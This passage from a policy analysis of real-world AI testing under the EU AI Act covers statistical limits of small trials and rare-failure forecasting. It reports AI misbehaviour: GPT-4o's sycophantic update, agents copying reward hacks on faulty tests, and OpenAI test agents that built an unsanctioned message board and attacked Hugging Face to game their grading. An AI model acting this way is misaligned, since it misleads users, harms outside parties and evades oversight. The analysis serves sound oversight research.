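That explains the omission of "reversed" better than the omission of "disregarded". A safety driver can often override a car's steering or braking, and lawmakers could have required this where feasible. The omission also applies to Section B systems whose outputs are easy to reverse. For example, if a system recommends leaving an aircraft part in service, an engineer can overrule it before the next flight.

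The remaining protections include the plan agreed with the authority, qualified overseers, inspections, incident reports and consent. Consent will mostly protect the people in the car, since a carmaker cannot ask every pedestrian for it. For everyone else on the road, the driver's ability to intervene matters most, so a national framework ought to require that the driver can do so.

Incident reporting is more important here than for a CV tool because it may be the only way to prevent a second accident. The European Commission's draft guidance places Section B products outside Article 73, but the draft predates Article 60a, which requires serious incidents during a test to be reported. A carmaker may therefore have to report a braking failure under the AI Act during a trial, but only under vehicle law once the car is on sale.

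### Harm without an incident

Much of this oversight begins when somebody notices an event, but slow harm may never produce a noticeable one. Suppose the CV tool ranks 1,500 applicants during a four-month test, 450 of them over 50, and reduces the share of the older group who get an interview from 20% to 15%. The tool ranks about 26 older applicants a week, and the number who get an interview falls from roughly five to four. No overseer could distinguish that drop from chance in any one week. Over the whole test, the number falls from 90 to about 68, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But none of the roughly 22 applicants who missed an interview can tell that the tool was the reason.

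An incident can develop gradually. The European Commission includes "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples and wants reporting to reveal harmful patterns early. It also counts harm caused indirectly, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes a mistaken diagnosis. A gradual fall in older applicants' chances could therefore be reportable. But the firm would have to add up its results to find the fall, and Article 73 does not require it to do so.

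The draft also sets a high threshold for psychological harm. It counts a psychological disease as serious when it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. A therapy chatbot that left two hundred users a little lonelier each month would probably not cause a reportable incident. Even a conspicuous event may fall outside the rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

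An authority that notices slow harm may also find it hard to stop the test. Article 76 allows intervention after a serious incident or where the test breaches a condition. If neither has happened, the firm could object that the authority has no ground to act. The authority's best answer would be that a firm that ignores a worsening trend is not overseeing the test "effectively", as point (j) requires. That argument is reasonable, but the firm can still attribute the trend to chance.

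### What a good testing plan can add

Defenders of the regime can reply that the testing plan exists to fill such gaps. By definition it must describe the monitoring, and the authority can refuse a plan that would detect only sudden failures. For the CV tool, a good plan might include:

- a running total of interview rates by age and sex, as well as the weekly figures
- a survey of applicants, including those whom the employers rejected
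- an analyst who works for neither the firm nor the employers
- a stopping rule, such as ending the test if older applicants' interview rate falls below an agreed share of the rate without the tool

The stopping rule is the most valuable of these, because Article 60(1) requires the firm to test according to its plan. Once the authority has approved the rule, a firm that ignores it breaks the law, and the authority has much clearer grounds to intervene.

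The rule needs to limit false alarms. Suppose the firm examines each week's figures separately and stops whenever a result would arise by chance only 5% of the time. Over 17 weeks, a harmless tool would have about a 58% chance of setting off at least one false alarm, and managers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Drug researchers deal with this by fixing the number of checks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one, and the CV firm could do the same.

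A survey can only measure what its questions cover. Users of the therapy chatbot who feel worse may also stop answering. The firm should ask about sleep, work and contact with friends before the test begins, and try to reach the people who leave.

All these measures are optional, which is the main difficulty. A careful firm will propose them and a careful authority will insist on them, but a plan with none of them can gain approval if the authority does not answer within 30 days. The Commission could make some of them standard in its implementing act on testing plans.

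With users' consent, a plan could also continue the survey after the test ends. Article 60 limits how long the firm may test the chatbot, but asking former users how they are doing six months after the firm switches it off is arguably no longer testing.

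## Time limits and numbers: what a test of this length can detect

What a firm can learn from a test depends on how long it runs and how many people take part, and Article 60 limits only the length.

### Six months, then six more on notice

Article 60(4)(f), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, limits a test to the time it needs to achieve its objectives, and to six months at most. The provider can add up to six months without the authority's agreement, but must first notify the authority and explain why the extra time is needed. If officials find the explanation unconvincing, they can argue that the test has run longer than its objectives require, which breaches a condition of Article 60 and lets them intervene. In a sandbox, they may waive the limit.

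The limit applies to the test as a whole, not to each subject. Someone who joins at the end of the fifth month has one month left, unless the firm extends the test.

Article 60 does not expressly bar a second test. Paragraph 2 allows testing "at any time" before release, and the article sets no waiting period or cap on the number of tests. If the hiring firm changes how its tool ranks CVs, it has a reason to test again, and it would submit a new plan for approval.

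Repeating the same test on an unchanged tool is legally riskier. Point (f) limits "the testing", which an authority could read as all the real-world testing of one system, and Article 3(57) requires testing to be temporary. Recital 141 lists the time limit among the measures that minimise risk and enable oversight, and repeating identical six-month tests would defeat that limit. The sensible reading is that a second test needs a new question or a materially different system. But where an authority's silence counts as approval, it has only 30 days to insist on this. If the firm runs its second test in another country, officials there may know of the first only from the EU register.

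### No events among 2,000 people

Suppose a firm tests a therapy chatbot on 2,000 people for 26 weeks. The firm worries that the chatbot will sometimes encourage a user to stop taking prescribed medicine, but the test finds no cases. How reassuring is this result?

Let p be the chance of the event in one exposure. The chance of no event in that exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of no event in n independent exposures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

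(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who have had no disastrous complications so far. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors. After six months, none of the 100 patients moved has had a cardiac arrest, but by the rule of three the true risk could still be 3%.

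For the chatbot, the natural unit is the user-week, which is one person using it for one week. The test covers 2,000 × 26 = 52,000 user-weeks, so the bound is 5.8 cases per 100,000 user-weeks. The table shows what tests of other sizes could rule out, again assuming no events:

| Test | User-weeks | Upper bound per 100,000 user-weeks | Weekly cases still possible among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
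| 30 people, 26 weeks | 780 | 385 | 385,000 |
| 2,000 people, 26 weeks | 52,000 | 5.8 | 5,800 |
| 2,000 people, 52 weeks | 104,000 | 2.9 | 2,900 |
| 115,000 people, 26 weeks | 3 million | 0.1 | 100 |

These are ceilings, and the true rate may be far lower, but even a much lower rate can mean a lot of harm. If the true rate were 1 per 100,000 users a week, the test on 2,000 people would record no cases about 59% of the time, and the chatbot would then produce 1,000 cases a week among 100 million users.

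### When the exposures are not independent

The calculation treats every user-week as independent, which overstates how much the test can detect. A woman who has used the chatbot safely for ten weeks will probably use it safely in the eleventh, because her medicines, her mood and her way of asking questions mostly stay the same. Her later weeks therefore add less information than a new user's first week.

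In the extreme case, where failure depends entirely on who the user is, the test contains 2,000 exposures rather than 52,000, and the bound rises to 150 per 100,000 people. For cases in between, statisticians divide the number of exposures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of weeks per person and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike one person's weeks are. Even if ρ is 0.1, the 52,000 user-weeks count as about 14,900 independent ones, and the bound is about 20 per 100,000. A firm that has seen no events has to guess ρ because it cannot estimate it from its own test.

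Gradual recruitment reduces the total further. If the 2,000 people join at a steady pace over the six months, they take part for 13 weeks on average, which halves the user-weeks and doubles the bound.

The rule of three also assumes that somebody notices every event. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) allowed for missed events when they searched about 700,000 ChatGPT responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, a clean sample of that size would give an upper bound of about 0.0004%. The researchers assumed only that their audit would catch a new kind of misbehaviour once it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once, so their threshold was 0.00286%, nearly seven times as high. Clinicians reading 2,000 people's therapy conversations would need a similar margin.

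### The same arithmetic for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If the cars caused no deaths, they would have to travel 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Google's fleet covered 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

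If the cars do kill people, a developer that wants to know the death rate to within 20% has to observe about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² = 96. At the human rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths. A few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the rate is no higher than the human one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries, and called for other methods and for rules that change as evidence comes in.

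*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) disputes the estimates in the billions of miles, arguing that they rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It finds that millions of miles could be enough under a different criterion. The objection has some merit against the figure of 8.8 billion miles, but it does not affect the figure of 275 million, which comes from the exact formula for zero events.

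### Comparing two groups

Many harms also occur without the product. Some people have a mental-health crisis whether or not they talk to a chatbot, so the firm has to compare its users with similar people who do not use it. The number it needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

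Suppose 0.15% of comparable people have a crisis during the test, and the chatbot raises that to 0.20%. Companies have measured signs of distress in a similar share of chatbot users. By the formula, detecting this rise would take about 110,000 people per group, or 220,000 in all. Among 100 million users, the same rise would mean 50,000 more people in crisis.

If the firm instead divides its 2,000 subjects into two equal groups, it can expect 1.5 crises in one and 2 in the other. Its chance of detecting the difference is about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm if the product were harmless. The chatbot would have to raise the crisis rate roughly eightfold for the firm to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

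Common outcomes need far fewer people. Detecting the CV tool's reduction of older applicants' interview rate from 20% to 15% would take about 900 older applicants per group. In the four-month plan, the tool ranks 450 older applicants, and about 450 more are available for comparison if recruiters work without it for half the vacancies. With those numbers, the firm would miss the effect about half the time. To reach 900 per group, it could use the extension and run the test for eight months at the same pace, or find more employers and finish in four. Either works for a harm like this one, which starts on the first day.

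### Rare failures and late failures

That exchange fails for harms that take time to develop. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one case of two imaginary failures, assuming that everyone joins on the first day and stays:

| Failure | 2,000 people, six months | 200,000 people, six months | 2,000 people, two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects 1 person in 50,000, in the first month | 4% | 98% | 4% |
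| Affects 1 person in 20, after nine months of use | 0% | 0% | Nearly 100% |

Testing a hundred times as many people makes the rare failure almost certain to appear, but does not help reveal the late one. The late failure is also much more common, and would harm 5% of the people who kept using the chatbot once it was on sale.

An extension to twelve months would reveal the late failure, as long as people joined in the first three months. Doubling the length of a test or the number of people halves the rule-of-three bound, but only the longer test includes months seven to twelve. An authority judging whether a firm has explained its need for an extension should therefore ask what the firm expects to happen in those months. If the firm only wants more data on early failures, it could recruit more people instead.

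The rule of three can hide this problem because it assumes a constant risk. Suppose the therapy chatbot becomes dangerous only to people who have used it for at least 20 weeks. Then only the last six weeks of each person's use are informative, which is 12,000 of the 52,000 user-weeks. The bound for those weeks is 25 per 100,000 user-weeks, and the test gives no bound for the time after week 26.

### Forecasting from near misses

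*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, proposes using near misses to make up for the shortage of data on rare failures. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. A tester who tries each request only once will almost certainly see a refusal, and so can't distinguish this request from one that the model would never answer.

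Jones and colleagues instead measure how likely each request is to produce the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They then study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests grows. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of, say, 1,000 requests of the kind that users will make.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each request.
3. Convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
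4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
5. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer requests.

If the line really is straight, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast applies the same factor again at each step:

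| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

The tester has probably never seen a harmful answer, yet can predict that some users will get one after a modest number of tries.

The forecast depends on three assumptions. Requests after release must come from the same distribution as those in the sample. The highest scores must follow the Gumbel pattern, one of three that extreme values generally follow. The sample must also be large enough for its ten highest scores to fall in the extreme tail.

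For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, those off by more than a factor of ten missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method therefore usually works well but occasionally fails badly, and a developer cannot tell beforehand which forecasts will fail.

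Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. They also tried 100,000 sets of standing instructions to see whether any would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. In that test, their forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

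The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but nobody can easily check that before release. A year of use by 100 million people is 5.2 billion user-weeks, 100,000 times the exposure in the chatbot test.

### What the 2026 studies add

The assumption about the distribution of requests has proved the weakest. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a failure triggered by one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompts, while ten billion prompts after release would contain about a hundred. If these prompts differ in kind from ordinary ones, scores on ordinary prompts reveal little about them, and no method of extrapolating from those scores will help. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast of the highest risk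 was too low for all eleven models examined in the paper.

This matters for tests that need consent, because the people who refuse may be the ones who would make the unusual requests. As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model so that its risk scores follow a straight line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. But they warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, so a developer would need other checks.

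*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how likely a model is to answer a request harmfully, using a tenth to a twentieth of the samples that plain repetition needs. The method alters a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then gives each harmful answer less weight according to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Testing each request only once can be misleading. In the paper's tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries.

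Wording made an even larger difference. The model Phi-4 had an estimated 5-in-a-trillion chance of answering harmfully to a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but a 1.5-in-1,000 chance when the request was plainly reworded with the same meaning. A tester who tries only one version of each question can therefore misjudge the risk by a factor of hundreds of millions.

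Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare failures in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, they first find prompts that produce moderately bad behaviour, then search near those for worse. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of four stages, the final behaviour has a probability of one in 10,000, and the tester doesn't have to wait for it to occur by chance. An outside inspector could use this method without access to the model's internals. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the results don't estimate how often users would encounter the behaviour.

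*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause failures, and reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies a harder range, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain sampling would take too much computation. The chatbot test's bound of 5.8 per 100,000 is just above that range.

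OpenAI's simulation comes closest to a real-world test without exposing anyone to the new model. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a new one. They counted misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the rates with those after release. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

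The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and the real software environment, which engineers can reduce. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. A simulation of one million conversations would also probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million.

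A start-up with its first therapy chatbot has no earlier conversations to replay. It could use public ones. When OpenAI's researchers did this, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But people who chose to share general chats in 2023 and 2024 may have little in common with patients.

These methods are worth requiring before a real-world test because they find rare bad replies without any human subjects. They do this by running many prompts, which is cheap, but they don't cover months of use. Each of the studies judges individual replies or short tasks, so a chatbot whose every message is harmless but whose users slowly withdraw from their friends would pass all of them.

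### Why keep tests short?

Every extra week of testing exposes people to a product that nobody has yet shown to meet the law's requirements, which is reason enough for some time limit. The limit should be firm because a provider could otherwise release a product and call it a test. Article 60 does not forbid charging for a system under test, so without a deadline the hiring firm could keep adding paying employers, describe them all as test partners and put off its conformity assessment for years. With a limit of six or twelve months, the firm must either stop or release the tool and accept the duties that go with release.

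Another argument for short tests is that developers often replace their models within months, so the results of a two-year test might apply to a version that no longer exists. This argument is weaker for harms that come from the type of product rather than the version, as dependence on a therapy chatbot might.

A time limit alone does little to limit exposure. It allows a six-month test on 300,000 people, which involves 7.8 million user-weeks, but, at least outside a sandbox, it rules out a two-year test on 500 people, which involves 52,000. Yet the smaller test could reveal a late failure and would be of little use as a disguised release. A cap on user-weeks, with permission for small groups to continue longer under closer supervision, would protect people better and yield more information.

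Defenders of the present rule can point to medicine, where regulators also usually approve new products before the balance of benefits and harms is fully known, as Onakpoya (2017) notes in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*. He recommends that investigators report even very rare events, because combining many trials can reveal a danger that no single trial would show. The same would work for short AI tests. Five clean tests of chatbots built on the same model, each with 52,000 user-weeks, would together lower the bound from 5.8 to about 1.2 per 100,000. But to combine the tests, an authority would first have to ask each firm for its figures, because the EU register does not require them.

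## Failures that appear only with many users or many agents

Combining the user-weeks from several small tests reveals more about rare harms, but even 10,000 test subjects cannot substitute for 100 million users, for three reasons. First, a harm too rare to show up in a test can happen thousands of times a week after release. Second, the public uses a product for things its testers never tried, and notices faults that nobody was measuring. Third, when people or AI agents influence one another, they behave differently than they would alone.

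### Rare events multiplied by many users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most detailed public figures on distress among chatbot users. It estimates the share of people using ChatGPT in a given week who show signs of each of three problems. The last two columns below apply these estimates to the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week at the time, and to the 2,000 people in the six-month test of a therapy chatbot.

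| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week among 800 million | User-weeks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 36 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 78 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 78 |

OpenAI got these figures by writing detailed guides to the signs of each problem, asking outside clinicians to check the guides, and searching real conversations for matches. It called the results an initial analysis that might change materially. Some people show signs of more than one problem, so the rows cannot be added up. The figure for suicide-related messages also includes implicit signs, while the figure for users counts only explicit ones.

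False alarms are a larger problem. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of all users, and three in seven of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledged it had to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, but it did not publish its detector's error rates.

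The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of those with signs of psychosis would have been ill anyway, although emotional attachment to ChatGPT cannot exist without the product.

OpenAI does not seem to have published newer estimates. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) reported more than one billion weekly users. If the shares had stayed the same, at least 700,000 people a week would show signs of psychosis or mania, and at least 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning. But the company has changed its models several times since 2025, so the shares may have risen or fallen.

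OpenAI described such conversations as extremely rare. Critics replied that they still involve hundreds of thousands of people, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025). Both are right, so a low percentage in a test report needs to be multiplied by the expected number of users to show how many people could be affected.

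A supervised test on 2,000 people would probably include some people in crisis. If the participants resembled ChatGPT's users, about 36 user-weeks would include signs of psychosis or mania, although these might come from only a handful of people who were ill for weeks. Clinicians reading the conversations would soon notice a chatbot that responded badly in half of those weeks. If it responded badly in one in a hundred such weeks, they would have about a 70% chance of seeing no bad response. Among 800 million users, the same failure rate would affect 5,600 people a week.

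The test would also reveal little about whether the chatbot makes people ill, because finding that out requires comparing very large groups. It might include even fewer people in crisis than the table suggests, because someone with psychosis may be unable to give informed consent and a careful firm would exclude people it knew to be at risk.

Having many users does not help a company detect a problem it is not looking for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore did not see the scale of the problem, despite having hundreds of millions of users. A test in which clinicians asked 2,000 people about sleep, delusions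 and suicidal thoughts might have given an earlier warning.

Simulation can cover part of the gap between a small test and a mass release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises the company's work on replaying old conversations with a new model. The method can measure problems that occur in at least about one in 200,000 messages. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about one message in 10,000, so the method could measure bad replies to those messages only if at least about one in twenty got one. It is better at predicting whether a known problem will get worse. When the rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

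### What users found and testers missed

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had tested the update on real users first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, describes what each check found:

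| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model was "slightly off" |
| A specific evaluation of sycophancy | None existed |

The company relied on favourable numbers despite a few experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

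The A/B test compared the models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences when they saw two answers side by side, and how they used the product. A flattering model can score well on all of these measures. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had therefore trained the model partly to win the approval that the test measured, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was good for users.

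A larger A/B test would have made the mistake worse. Suppose 52% of users prefer the flattering model. With 1,000 side-by-side choices, a lead that small could easily be due to chance. A test with 100,000 choices would rule out chance, so the firm would launch the model with more confidence.

OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the number of weekly users as 500 million. If all of them received the update, their total exposure was roughly 300 million user-weeks, about 6,000 times that of the therapy-chatbot test.

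A supervised test of a few thousand people, or far fewer, could have caught this failure because sycophancy was common. OpenAI had enough users in its trial but asked them the wrong question. If the old model endorsed a user's bad plan in 20% of relevant conversations and the new one did so in 35%, independent readers would normally need about 135 such conversations with each model to detect the difference.

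The same could happen in a test under Article 60. If the test of the CV-ranking tool measured only whether recruiters liked it, a tool that put their existing favourites first would get excellent results. An official reading the test plan could usefully ask how a bad product might score well, and whether subjects can report problems in their own words to someone who will read the reports.

OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems like this one as grounds for blocking a launch, and to consider an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback. Both measures are sensible, but the volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, who may be less inclined to complain about flattery.

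Some discoveries are harder to make before release. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. A testing plan has no measure for a use that nobody expects. A city testing a benefits chatbot would recruit people with questions about benefits, and would probably not learn how the chatbot responds to someone who is lonely.

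A firm can make its search for unexpected problems more open-ended. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to examine millions of live conversations and explain what went wrong. Users apparently could not perceive some of the faults the judges found. An authority could ask for the same kind of review in a small test, but the review would find common faults and few rare ones.

### When people share one system

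An acceptable error rate can cause serious harm when decisions interact, even if the rate stays the same. Suppose a well-qualified woman applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes were independent, her chance of being wrongly rejected by all ten would be one in 10 billion. If they all used the same CV tool and it judged her the same way each time, the chance would be one in ten. Real employers share some prejudices, so the first figure is too low, but the difference would still be large.

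Each employer would see a 10% error rate in both cases. A test at a supermarket, an insurer and a logistics company would miss the problem too, unless many people applied to all three. The authority would have to ask what happens if most employers in a region buy the tool. The firm could partly answer that with a simulation that sends the same CVs to many imaginary vacancies.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

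Researchers can assemble large groups of AI agents in a laboratory. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with designs fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that included a faulty automatic test, which correct code always failed. The instructions banned special tricks for passing the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it used such a trick to pass the faulty test.

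In most experiments, the agents could open a file showing code that their teammates had submitted, with a label saying whether the system had accepted or rejected it. The main model, gpt-5.6-luna, behaved very differently depending on what was in the file:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the file | 4% |
| In a team, with a teammate's accepted cheat in the file | 94% |
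| After an AI reviewer had judged the cheat, rejecting it in nearly every case | 34% |

Other models also cheated more when they saw one accepted cheat. For gpt-4.1, the share that cheated was 9% without such an example and 86% with one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only this one Anthropic model and notes that, in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A good result for one model is therefore poor evidence of how the next version will behave.

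Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Among the others, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

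In a separate experiment with teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a cheat that had no label. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Supervisors who correct a bad example after the software has approved it may therefore be too late.

Group size had little effect on these results. When the file was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. A single sentence could have a much larger effect. When agents working alone read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence.

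A supervised test could therefore detect this failure with very few agents and no human subjects. In many of the experiments, no teammates were present, and Vaid put an earlier agent's code in the file instead. A provider could do the same in an afternoon before asking for permission to test on the public. But testing one agent at a time on a clean task would have missed the problem, and Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during evaluations.

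It is less clear how much cheating would spread in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The evidence on lasting effects is mixed. In one experiment, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. But in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

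### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a far larger group of agents cooperated without anyone planning it. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, some running an unreleased model. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, which evaluates AI models, conducted it with a researcher from Redwood Research. On 8 July, an agent given an impossible task set up an unsanctioned message board, and more than 50 others were using it within hours. Eventually about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which began on 11 July. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how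 the software would score their work, so that they could pass by tricking it.

One of the agents assigned jobs to hundreds of others, some of which delegated parts of their own jobs. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls this a sprawling hierarchy. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the rest. According to METR, the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone.

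The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, although they considered those agents often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, and it limited the outside review mostly to the week from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) also reports. The review did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had a copy of the board, so the broad facts about who communicated and when look reliable, but their conclusions about motives are more tentative.

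A small test would probably have missed the full attack. If one agent in 10,000 sets up such a board, a board would appear in about 10% of tests with 1,000 agents, and there might be too few other agents with impossible tasks to organise anything ambitious. A tester who suspected the danger could instead give 50 agents impossible tasks and a way to communicate. That might well reveal the first steps, such as sharing ways to cheat, but not how far a group of 700 would go.

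Better supervision might also have helped. Nearly three days passed between the first message and the start of the attack, so someone reading the messages between agents would have had a chance to intervene. Checking only whether each agent had finished its own task would have revealed little. A testing plan for agents should therefore specify which channels the agents share and who monitors those channels.

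Article 60 does not explicitly require this. It protects human subjects, and a plan's description of the population need not mention how many agents will run or whether they can communicate. A city testing a benefits agent on 2,000 claimants could give each claimant an isolated agent, or it could let all 2,000 agents write to a common memory. Both tests would have 2,000 subjects. Counting subjects can also leave out those whom a test of agents puts at risk. Hugging Face, for example, was not a subject of OpenAI's test, and nobody had asked for its consent.

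### From a few thousand to ten million

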